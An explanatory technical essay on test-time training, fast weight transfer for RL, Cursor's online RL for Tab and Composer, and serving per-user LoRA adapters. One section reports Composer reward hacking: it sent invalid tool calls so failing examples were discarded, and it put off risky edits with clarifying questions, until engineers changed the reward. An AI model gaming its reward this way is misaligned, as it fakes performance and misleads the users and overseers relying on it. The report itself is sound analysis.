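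Part of the loss is recoverable. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) starts from a rule in which each token has its own learning rate η_t and its own decay factor γ_t, which shrinks the existing weights slightly before the new gradient goes in. Leaving out momentum, the weights after a chunk of C tokens are

W_C = (γ₁γ₂⋯γ_C) W₀ + Σ η_t (γ_{t+1}⋯γ_C) G_t

G_t is the update direction (the negative gradient) from token t. The factors in front of it are single numbers, so they take little compute, and the GPU can still do the compute-heavy matrix work once per chunk. Token order matters again because later tokens shrink the contributions of earlier ones. Over 65,536 tokens, the result matched a token-by-token calculation to within two parts in a million.

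Models trained this way, with up to 1.3 billion weights, still found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than their training texts. But the method still computes every gradient using the weights from the start of the chunk, so it doesn't fix the double correction.

### Learning by predicting the next token

Each layer described so far has its own loss. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the loss that language models normally train on. Its model reads about 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted them, and takes a gradient step. The paper describes this as continual learning applied to a long text.

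A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a small ordinary network called an MLP. In this design only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers cover only the previous 8,000 tokens.

Tandon and colleagues varied the number of changing layers in a 24-layer model. One or three were too few to make good use of longer texts. Six were enough, and twelve did about as well.

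Their largest models had 3 billion weights. At every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, these models predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and the advantage didn't shrink as texts got longer. At 128,000 tokens they also processed the input 2.7 times faster on an H100.

The test-time-training model was much worse at exact recall. It retrieved a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full-attention model. A model with the same 8,000-token window and no test-time training also scored 5%. The updates had improved general prediction without storing this kind of detail, so they are a poor substitute for attention when a user needs a specific fact from a long document.

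Training was also slower at 8,000 tokens, the length normally used for most training, where it took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. The outer loop has to calculate how a change in the starting weights would affect all the later updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. Some of the slowdown comes from software. The fastest standard attention program for NVIDIA GPUs can't calculate gradients of gradients, so Tandon and colleagues couldn't use it in training. They suggest writing a replacement, or starting from an already trained transformer so that only the last part of training uses test-time training.

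The choice of 1,000 tokens was also a compromise. The model clearly predicted worse with larger chunks. Smaller chunks used the GPU so inefficiently, and made training so unstable, that Tandon and colleagues found them difficult to experiment with. The instability isn't a hardware problem, since a gradient from a few tokens is noisy on any machine.

### Adding fast weights to an existing model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid training a new model from scratch. They leave the attention layers alone and turn the last matrix of existing MLPs into fast weights. The update is

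W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the inputs to the matrix for every token in the chunk, and V̂ holds targets built from the tokens that follow. The update is a gradient step on a loss that is lower when outputs point in the same direction as their targets. W doesn't appear in the added term, so a GPU can calculate the updates for many chunks in parallel and add them up afterwards. The drawback is that the update doesn't account for what the weights already store, so if a text repeats itself, the layer adds a similar correction each time.

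Feng and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, and trained it on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without fast weights. On RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and use information in long texts, fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights improved by two to three points at 64,000 tokens. These gains are modest, but the updates had a negligible effect on reading speed and memory use.

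The best chunk sizes were 512 and 1,024 tokens, and smaller chunks did worse. This differs from what Sun and colleagues found, probably because the fast weights in their 2024 models replaced attention and had to track every token. In this design, attention still tracks every token, so the fast weights can change more slowly. The chunk size that suits a GPU is therefore also about the best one for accuracy in this design.

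Later designs still process the input in chunks but change what happens within or between them. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model processes each chunk using only the updates from earlier chunks, so the answer to a prediction can't influence that prediction. *Select-TTT* (2026) extends the in-place method by selecting updates, while still doing most of the work in large matrix multiplications.

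In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) let all layers of a model share one memory, so an early layer can read what a late layer wrote in the previous chunk. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 760-million-weight model scored 27.9% on RULER with the shared memory, compared with 25.7% with separate memories of the same total size. Full attention scored 34.2%. Sharing also made training up to 1.39 times faster, apparently because the GPU could do one large update per chunk instead of many small ones.

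Cai and colleagues also tested a trained 124-million-weight model by stopping it from writing to its fast weights. Its prediction loss rose by only about 0.008, while typical losses for models of that size were around 3.1. The model's predictions evidently depended mostly on its slow weights and attention window.

### Did GPUs pick the winner?

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but progress sped up only after they moved from CPUs to GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

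Hooker expects specialised chips to make the problem worse. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs, which makes them hard to develop further. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI and adds that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that current machines can run.

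Test-time training is a fairly good way to check this argument, because researchers have tried different versions of it on the same chips. GPUs clearly didn't prevent it, since every language model in this section learned on conventional hardware as it read its input. In the in-place version, the learning took almost no extra time.

Between 2024 and 2026, the usual chunk of input that these models process before each update grew from 16 tokens to 512 or more, in large part because GPUs run more efficiently on larger chunks.

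GPUs favoured certain learning rules as well as certain step sizes. DeltaNet and its relatives update after every token, and Tandon and colleagues note that developers have tested one of them at large scale in the model Kimi Linear. Their memory is a single matrix with a linear update rule, so a GPU can combine many updates in groups instead of waiting for each one to finish. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives further per-token rules that allow the same kind of parallel training. GPUs are least suited to a large nonlinear network that changes after every token, because its updates can't be combined this way. If researchers have missed a better method because of the hardware lottery, it is probably of this kind.

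Hooker concedes it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The experiments here give only partial and conflicting evidence. Smaller steps helped the 2024 models and chunks above 1,000 tokens hurt the end-to-end ones, but the in-place models did best with medium-sized chunks. On balance, GPUs have probably made these models somewhat less accurate on text, but larger memories and window attention seem able to recover much of that loss.

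Even a chip with no memory bottleneck wouldn't remove the whole penalty. If each update depends on the result of the one before, the chip has to process a document one token at a time, however quickly it accesses its weights. This is a serious drawback for a model reading a long report, but it matters much less for a device listening to speech, where the tokens arrive one at a time anyway.

The long gap between the first fast weights and the current models is weak evidence that poorly suited hardware delayed fast weights in particular. Fast weights are useful only inside a neural network that already works well, so anything that delayed neural networks delayed them too.

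### What happens when the text ends

These models usually discard what they have learned. Sun and colleagues start every text from the same fast weights. Feng and colleagues restore the original matrix at the end of each document so that information can't leak into the next, and Cai and colleagues also reset. This falls well short of continual learning, because a model could read a whole book and begin the next one with exactly the weights it had before.

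GPUs don't require the reset. A program could save the changed weights, although storing and loading a separate set for every user takes extra storage and time. Keeping the changes can also improve performance. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot's control network trained on video of its workspace and improved much more when the researchers didn't reset it.

Keeping the weights useful over a very long run of updates is harder. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026), which reconstructs scenes from images, keeps a second, stable set of "anchor" weights and pulls the most important fast weights back towards them to prevent drift. For language, the outer loop prepares a model only for texts of the lengths it trained on. Cai and colleagues trained a model on texts of 32,000 tokens and tested it on longer ones. It kept its small advantage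 in prediction up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 it was no better at finding specific information than a model with window attention alone.

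## How quickly can a data centre update a model that is in use?

A data centre can make lasting changes to a model by training it on one group of machines and sending the new weights to the machines that serve it. AI companies have worked hard to speed up this transfer, mostly because reinforcement learning repeats it often.

### Why the weights have to travel

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and receives a number, called a reward, for how well it did. Training then changes the weights so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. For example, a coding model might try to fix a bug and receive a reward based on whether the program then passes its tests.

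Each attempt, or rollout, is generated as ordinary text and can run to many thousands of tokens. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that specialised serving programs generate rollouts up to 12 times faster than general training software. Many RL systems therefore use separate groups of machines for training and serving. The training machines hold the gradients, the optimizer's averages and the master copy of the weights, while the serving machines hold only the weights they need to generate text.

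After each training step, the serving machines still have the old weights, but the standard RL update assumes that the rollouts came from the model being updated. A lag of up to about eight steps seems to do little harm, according to earlier work that Miahi and Belilovsky cite, but longer lags can make training unstable. The training machines therefore send new weights after every step or every few steps. A full copy of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is 2 TB.

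The same transfer can update a model that serves the public, so its speed in RL systems is a good indication of how quickly a data centre could update such a model.

### From disk to direct writes

In the simplest method, the trainer saves a checkpoint to disk and every serving machine loads it. For Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, the process takes several minutes, according to LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*.

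A broadcast sends the updated weights from the training GPUs to the serving GPUs without going through disk. Large models are spread over many GPUs, so the training GPUs first assemble each layer from its pieces. A few of them then send the whole layer to every serving GPU. If eight serving GPUs share a layer, each keeps an eighth of what it receives and discards the rest. Most of the training GPUs have nothing to send, and one slow receiver can delay the whole group.

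The third route is remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Every training GPU can take part, and each serving GPU gets only the piece of the model it needs. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at the AI search company Perplexity. Hao, Hegde and colleagues built another for vLLM, a widely used serving program (*Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*). Moonshot's own software normally uses an optimised broadcast (*checkpoint-engine 0.4.0*, 2026).

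All four groups have timed Kimi K2:

| System | GPUs | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0*, broadcast | 256 H20s | 16.0 s, plus 1.2 s to plan the transfer | Moving weights from CPU to GPU memory, broadcasting them and loading them into the serving program |
| LMSYS, broadcast | 256 H100s for training, 256 for serving | 53.3 s | Everything between pausing and resuming the serving program |
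| LMSYS, direct writes | The same | 7.2 s | The same |
| Hao and colleagues, direct reads | 256 H100s for training, 128 for serving | 7.5 s | Assembling, sending and processing the weights |
| Licker and colleagues, direct writes | 256 for training, 128 for serving | 1.3 s | Copying, preparing and writing the weights in overlapping stages |

Moonshot also reports that an update across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. These times are not directly comparable, because Hao and colleagues sent 2 bytes per weight, while LMSYS and Perplexity used a format that takes about 1. LMSYS measured from pause to resume, so its figure is probably the closest to the interruption a user would notice.

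Faster updates also require more memory and add complexity. LMSYS's method needs an extra 32 GB of CPU memory for each training process, and it doesn't speed up updates for every model. For a model with 30 billion weights, direct writes took 4.2 seconds, while the broadcast took 2.5.

### What sets the transfer time

Much of the improvement came from software. Hao and colleagues tested successive versions of it on the same 32 H100s, using a model with 235 billion weights. The original broadcast took 64.7 seconds. A first version of direct transfer took 25.0 seconds, but it still assembled every weight on every training GPU. The next version left most of the pieces in place and took 5.6 seconds. Overlapping the remaining stages reduced the time to 3.5 seconds, about 18 times faster than the original broadcast, with no change in hardware.

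LMSYS had a similar experience. In an early design, sending the weights took less time than any other stage. Registering memory with the network card took tens of seconds, so the engineers moved that work to the start of the run.

The network limits how quickly a model can be updated. In the Kimi K2 test by Hao and colleagues, each copy of the model occupied 32 GPUs, so each GPU had to receive about 62.5 GB. At 50 GB per second, that takes 1.25 seconds. Their system sends groups of layers one after another to avoid running out of memory, which raises the expected minimum to 5 seconds. They measured an actual time of 7.5 seconds.

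Writing 62.5 GB into an H100's own memory would take about 0.02 seconds at its full bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so the connection between memory and processor accounts for a tiny part of the delay. Most of the delay comes from having many copies of the model on different machines. A data centre full of chips that compute in memory would still have to send new weights to every copy and then program them into the arrays.

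Faster transfers matter a great deal for RL training. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training systems, could complete a training step on GLM-5 in under five minutes, but sending the new weights took 60 to 90 seconds. Its *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes how direct transfers reduced this to about 4 seconds for GLM-5.2. Models are also growing. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, say that training all of Kimi K3's nearly 3 trillion weights heavily strains communication and storage as well as training.

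For a public service, even the slower systems are fast enough for frequent updates. A pause of 7.2 seconds would take up 12% of the serving time if it happened once a minute, but only 1.2% if it happened once every ten minutes. A service could also update its copies of the model in turn, so that some were always available.

### Why most 16-bit weights don't change

The methods above send every weight, but rounding leaves most of the serving machines' weights unchanged after an RL step.

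Most large models now use a 16-bit format called BF16. Near 0.8, its neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, compared with 0.0005 in the older FP16 format, because BF16 spends more of its bits on covering a wide range of sizes. BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by about half a gap before its stored value changes, which is roughly

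|Δw| ≈ |w| / 256

RL steps are much smaller than this. A common learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶, and Adam usually changes a weight by about the learning rate or less, because it divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size.

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives 0.019 as a typical weight. Such a weight has to move by about 0.019/256, or 7 × 10⁻⁵, before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 25 steps in the same direction. Dividing by 256 is an approximate rule. BF16 values near 0.019 are actually 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, and moving half that distance takes about 20 steps. A weight that starts close to a rounding boundary can cross it in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky measured smaller typical weights, with medians from 0.010 to 0.018 in five models, for which the same rule gives 13 to 23 steps.

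The small changes add up in the 32-bit master copy. After each step, the trainer rounds this copy to 16 bits for the serving machines. Most weights round to the same value as before, and a few jump to the next one.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and compared the 16-bit weights from one step to the next. On average, 98.9% to 99.4% of the weights were identical, even though about 99% of all weights had a nonzero gradient at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed in a model with 30 billion weights.

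Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky ran a check with a 32-bit master copy, using a model whose median weight was 0.018. If a weight of that size moved in one direction by the learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, at every step, it would reach a new BF16 value about every 40 steps, so about 2.5% of such weights would change at each step. The measured share of weights that changed per step across the whole model was below 0.6%. Many updates must have been smaller than the learning rate or have partly cancelled each other over successive steps.

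### Learning with only a low-precision copy

A system that keeps only the 16-bit copy loses these small updates permanently, because each step starts from the rounded value. More informative training data is unlikely to help, because Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient. With common settings, a single Adam step can't exceed ten times the learning rate, which is 3 × 10⁻⁵ here and less than half the update needed to change a stored weight of 0.019.

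In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for a typical single step to change, unless they were near a rounding boundary.

Coarser formats make the problem worse. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight w must change by about |w|/16 before its stored value changes in a common 8-bit format. A weight of 0.019 would then need roughly 400 steps in the same direction, although the format's scaling factors would alter that number. Jiang (2026) reports in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* that 0.15% to 0.5% of the weights changed per step in one run that served a model in 8-bit form.

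A machine that only serves a model, or a phone that stores a compressed one, could therefore run thousands of small RL updates and learn very little. There are several ways round this:

- It could keep a 32-bit master copy, at a cost of 4 more bytes per weight.
- It could use a larger learning rate. The rates in initial training are 100 to 1,000 times higher, but raising the rate makes RL unstable.
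- It could round at random, in proportion to distance. A weight a fortieth of the way to the next value would then round up one time in forty, and the changes would be right on average. This adds noise to each individual weight.

This hardware constraint on gradual learning comes from limited memory capacity and numerical precision, so putting the memory next to the processor would not remove it.

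### Sending only the changes

Rounding also reduces the amount of data needed to send an update. Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSE method compares the old and new 16-bit weights, then sends only the positions and new values of those that differ. The receiver overwrites the old values to get an exact copy of the new weights, which a checksum confirms.

Researchers tested PULSE on two models with 7 billion weights each, one learning mathematics and the other programming. Each run used one GPU for training and volunteers' machines around the world for rollouts. The average update was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy of the model. At the trainer's connection speed of about 400 megabits per second, a full copy would take nearly five minutes to send and the update about two seconds. Each model's accuracy on its own task rose by about 50 percentage points, so sending only the changes didn't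 stop the models from learning.

Hugging Face built a similar system in which the training and serving machines exchange weights through shared online storage. In one logged update of a small model, the whole exchange took about 9 seconds, but the serving program paused for only 1.1 seconds. It kept generating text with the old weights the rest of the time.

Companies use the same idea at a much larger scale. Fireworks, which trains and serves models for other businesses, measured an average update of 20.3 GiB for a trillion-weight model whose full copy is 1,024 GiB, according to Hugging Face. Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that sending a new version to clusters around the world takes a few minutes, including well under one minute for the swap in GPU memory.

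Cursor also sends compressed changes through shared storage. Its Composer 2 coding model has about a trillion weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes serving machines that can load new weights partway through an attempt at a task, so the attempt can begin with one version of the model and finish with another. This happens in training, on simulated coding sessions.

The saving depends partly on the optimizer. Jiang points out that the rounding argument applies to Adam and that nobody has yet shown whether it holds for Muon, which some developers now use instead.

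### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor has also put this kind of loop into its public products, starting with Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025 Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or ignored suggestion gave Cursor some evidence about what users wanted.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

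0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Each update needs fresh data from the newest version, so Cursor has to release a version of Tab before it can train the next. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both percentages are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

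In 2026 Cursor applied the method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. The training system calculates a change to all the weights.
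3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of coding tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the next cycle begins.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Cursor published no error margins. But the figures come from real work, and they show that a deployed model can improve through repeated weight updates on conventional machines.

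### When the model exploited its reward

Composer also found two ways to earn a better reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that a model sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example would then be discarded and the model would avoid a negative reward. Cursor had deliberately let Tab earn zero by showing nothing, but it had given Composer a similar option by accident. It fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

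The second behaviour was harder to spot because it is often useful. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The reward never discouraged this, so the rate of editing began to fall sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward.

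Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, and that each case works as a bug report. This is plausible for behaviour that annoys users enough to lower the reward. In these two cases, though, rewards from real sessions favoured the wrong behaviour until engineers stepped in. Nothing in those rewards would have stopped a system that updated itself unsupervised, and a faster update cycle would have strengthened the behaviour sooner.

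### Hours for the cycle, seconds for the weights

Composer's five-hour cycle lasts 18,000 seconds, so a 7.2-second transfer would take up 0.04% of it. LMSYS's 53-second broadcast would take up 0.3%, and sending the weights to clusters around the world in three minutes would take up 1%. Making the transfer instant would therefore barely shorten the cycle.

Cursor doesn't break down the five hours, but the calculation itself probably takes a noticeable part of them. Composer 2 uses about 32 billion of its weights per token. At six operations per weight, training on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A thousand GPUs that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about eight minutes for each billion tokens, and a smaller cluster would take proportionally longer. More or faster processors would shorten this stage, but faster memory would not help much with batches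 this large.

The other stages are collecting feedback and testing. Cursor needs large batches of user responses to make progress because the responses are noisy, and the response to a suggested edit can take up to an hour to arrive. Testing before release adds more time, and it limits updates far more at most companies than at Cursor.

The same kind of hardware can update a model faster without these delays, as it does in RL training on automatically scored tasks. In the PULSE runs, a program calculated the rewards, and the trainer made up to eight updates in about six minutes.

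Cursor now operates as Grok Build. Its *Composer* page still lists learning from user interactions, and the current model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same open model as Composer 2. Other companies have since made weight transfer faster, but Prime Intellect, Fireworks and Jiang's employer, Modal, were mainly describing systems for training runs. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, a speaker named Brown said that getting a useful learning signal from real-world use still needs engineering and research.

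Feedback may also become slower. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Users would then judge finished work, which should make each response more informative, but there would be fewer responses.

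## What does it cost to give each user a separately learning model?

Cursor combines feedback from all its users into one model. A model that learned from each user separately would need private weights for each one, and most of the extra cost would come from serving those weights. On the GPU in the earlier example, a full update from a thousand-token lesson takes 78 milliseconds, while generating a thousand-token reply for one user alone takes about 2 seconds.

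### Why shared weights are cheap to serve

To generate a token, a GPU reads all of the model's weights from memory. If 64 people are using the same weights, the GPU can process their requests as a batch, reading each weight once and using it for all 64 next tokens.

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, so a GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth can read all the weights in 2 milliseconds. If 64 users share the model, the arithmetic to generate one token for each of them takes about 1 millisecond, and the GPU can do it while the weights arrive. Each user therefore gets a token every 2 milliseconds, as quickly as if nobody else were using the GPU.

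With 64 private copies, the GPU would have to read 1,024 GB to generate one token for each user, which would take 128 milliseconds. Each user would get about 8 tokens per second instead of 500. The copies also wouldn't fit on one GPU, since they would fill most of the memory of eight H200s.

A service could give each user a private copy of the model, but it would need many times more hardware to serve the same number of users. A chip that computes in memory wouldn't have to fetch the weights, but it would still need 64 separate sets of arrays to hold copies for 64 users.

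### Adding a small private part

A LoRA adapter makes only a small part of the model private. For each frozen weight matrix W, it adds two thin matrices, A and B:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

Matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and matrix B expands them to the size of the output. Training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, A and B together have about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

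An operator can merge an adapter into the model by adding BA to W. This removes the adapter's extra work for each token but gives each user a full copy of the model, so the GPU can no longer batch different users' requests. If the model's weights are stored in 8 or 4 bits, rounding can also erase the adapter's small changes, as Tran and Yu (2026) note in *EpiLoRA*. A separate adapter avoids this by storing its values at higher precision.

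Suppose each of the 64 users has an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, that implies a rank of about 30 if the adapter covers every layer, based on parameter counts in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. Each adapter takes up 160 MB, and all 64 take up about 10 GB. Together they add 1.3 milliseconds to each step, so each user gets a token every 3.3 milliseconds. Many real adapters are smaller. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public adapters.

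### Mixing adapters in one batch

To serve several adapters together, a server multiplies all the inputs by W in one operation, then applies each request's own A and B. Two systems from 2023 made this practical. Punica provided GPU programs that select each request's adapter within a batch. *S-LoRA* kept its adapters in CPU memory and copied the active ones to the GPU. It could serve 2,000 adapters, with up to four times the throughput of separate merged copies. Throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters grew, but in most experiments it levelled off at around 100 adapters, because the number active at any moment stopped rising.

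An adapter often slows a model more than its size in bytes would suggest. Tran and Yu found that, for one weight matrix on an H100, reading the adapter takes about 1 microsecond, but running the chain of small GPU programs that applies it takes about 13. On a newer GPU, one adapter slowed an 8-billion-weight model by 16% with 16-bit weights and by 43% with 4-bit weights. The slowdown is larger with 4-bit weights because the rest of the model runs faster while the adapter takes about the same time.

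EpiLoRA hides much of this delay by calculating Ax while the GPU is still reading W. For a single user on an H100, the adapter added 0.4 milliseconds of GPU time per token, compared with 1.9 milliseconds in vLLM. With 32 adapters, the advantage was much smaller, and EpiLoRA's throughput was 1% to 9% higher than vLLM's. An 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B generated about 6,300 tokens per second on one H100 with either system.

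A server slows down as it serves more adapters. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on Mistral 7B in *LoRazor*, going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per step from 36 to 80 milliseconds. Much of the increase came from software that, for each adapter, reserved enough GPU work for the whole batch, even if few requests used that adapter. Fixing this and tuning the GPU programs made the server 2.4 times faster on the same hardware. Also dropping adapters partway through many answers raised the speedup to 3 times, but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across the tests.

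Published speed-ups are hard to compare. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems and found that the baseline called "vLLM" referred to at least five different set-ups. Each system's main test typically used 20 adapters, and only ten systems were tested with 1,000 or more.

Personal adapters would also be harder to serve than the shared adapters in use today. In one production service with more than a thousand adapters, the five most popular received over 70% of requests. If every user had a personal adapter, few requests in a batch would use the same one. Li and colleagues found that both their system and vLLM ran more slowly when requests were spread evenly across adapters.

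Storage is a smaller problem. Mind Lab, which builds training and serving software, created a catalogue of a million adapters for its paper *MinT* (2026). One serving program kept hundreds of them in CPU memory and handled up to 64 different ones in a batch. A 252 MiB adapter for a 4-billion-weight model took 0.036 seconds to load, while merging it into the model and loading the full copy took 72 seconds.

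Loading one user's adapter can still delay other users. In one of Mind Lab's tests with a larger model, loading new adapters made the slowest 5% of requests wait more than 20 seconds for a first token, even though those users' adapters were already loaded. Mind Lab reduced the delays by loading new adapters in the background before making them available.

### Training while serving

Training needs about 16 bytes of memory per trainable weight, or 1.3 GB for each adapter in the example. The server can move this data elsewhere when the adapter isn't being trained. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that training an adapter takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Training on a thousand tokens would then take about 32 milliseconds. One GPU could do this for each of 1,000 users in about 32 seconds, plus the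 time to swap their data in and out.

Some of this capacity is already idle. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding service that left about 40% of its GPU capacity unused on average. The forward pass of training is the same calculation as reading a prompt, so the DeltaServe system adds training examples to batches of ordinary requests. The backward pass runs separately and gives way to new requests. On a recording of the service's traffic, DeltaServe trained 2.9 times as fast as an earlier system and met every response-time target.

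DeltaServe trained only one adapter in its main test. Mind Lab's system trains several by switching between them on a model that stays in memory. It trained three adapters for a 4-billion-weight model in 1,736 seconds, compared with 3,081 seconds when it trained them one after another, because one adapter could train while another was idle.

A service can also avoid running gradient descent for each user. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce adapters from documents. The frozen language model reads a document once, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into an adapter. This takes less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more to train an adapter on the same document.

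On a reading test, a 2-billion-weight model using only the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input. That is good for such a fast update, but a user who could supply the passage would get better answers.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With a generated adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in documents it could no longer see, compared with about 63% without the adapter. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent repeatedly from a supervisor's spoken or written comments, which is closer to continual learning than reading a single document.

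### Services already hold private data

The record that a transformer's attention layers keep of a conversation, called the attention cache, is already private to each user. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and for every token each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a key and 1,024 for a value. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, takes 16 GiB of memory, slightly more than a full copy of the weights. An adapter 1% the size of the model takes as much memory as about 1,200 tokens of conversation.

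| What the GPU reads to give 64 users one token each | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 16 GB | 2 ms |
| Shared weights and private adapters | 26 GB | 3.3 ms |
| Shared weights and 4,000-token conversations | 50 GB | 6.2 ms |
| Private full copies | 1,024 GB | 128 ms |
| Shared weights and 131,072-token conversations | 1,116 GB | 139 ms |

Services already hold this much private data in memory for each user during long conversations, so the memory needed for adapters is unlikely to be what stops them from offering private learning. The comparison favours adapters less in newer models that need smaller caches. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, replaces most of its attention layers with linear attention, whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

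Private adapters also limit how much a service can reuse its caches. Kliukovkin notes that a cache made with one adapter is generally invalid with another. A service can normally calculate the cache for a shared set of instructions once and reuse it for everyone, but private adapters prevent this. Updating a user's adapter also makes that user's existing cache out of date, so the service has to recalculate it or use a cache that doesn't match the new adapter.

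### What stored text can replace

The text of a conversation takes far less space than its cache. The text of a 131,072-token conversation is about half a megabyte, so a service can save it and rebuild the cache when the user returns. On the example GPU, rebuilding takes about 2 seconds of arithmetic for the weights and another 4 or 5 for attention. Retrieval takes less computation, because a program searches the saved text and gives the model only the relevant parts.

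Stored text is usually better than an adapter for facts. The model can quote the text exactly, and the user can read, correct or delete it. Removing one fact from an adapter is much harder because the same weights also encode other information.

Text in the prompt is a weaker substitute for practice. Without an adapter, Mistral 7B solved 10.5% of the school mathematics problems in Li and colleagues' tests. An adapter trained on 6,726 problems raised this to 54.3%. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which a few examples in the prompt could also teach. But all the training problems would probably take around a million tokens, which is too many for the prompt, and the model would have to process them again whenever the cache was lost, whereas the service pays to train an adapter only once.

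### How much an adapter can learn

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences, which contain no patterns. On a small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 for full training. Adapters on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers.

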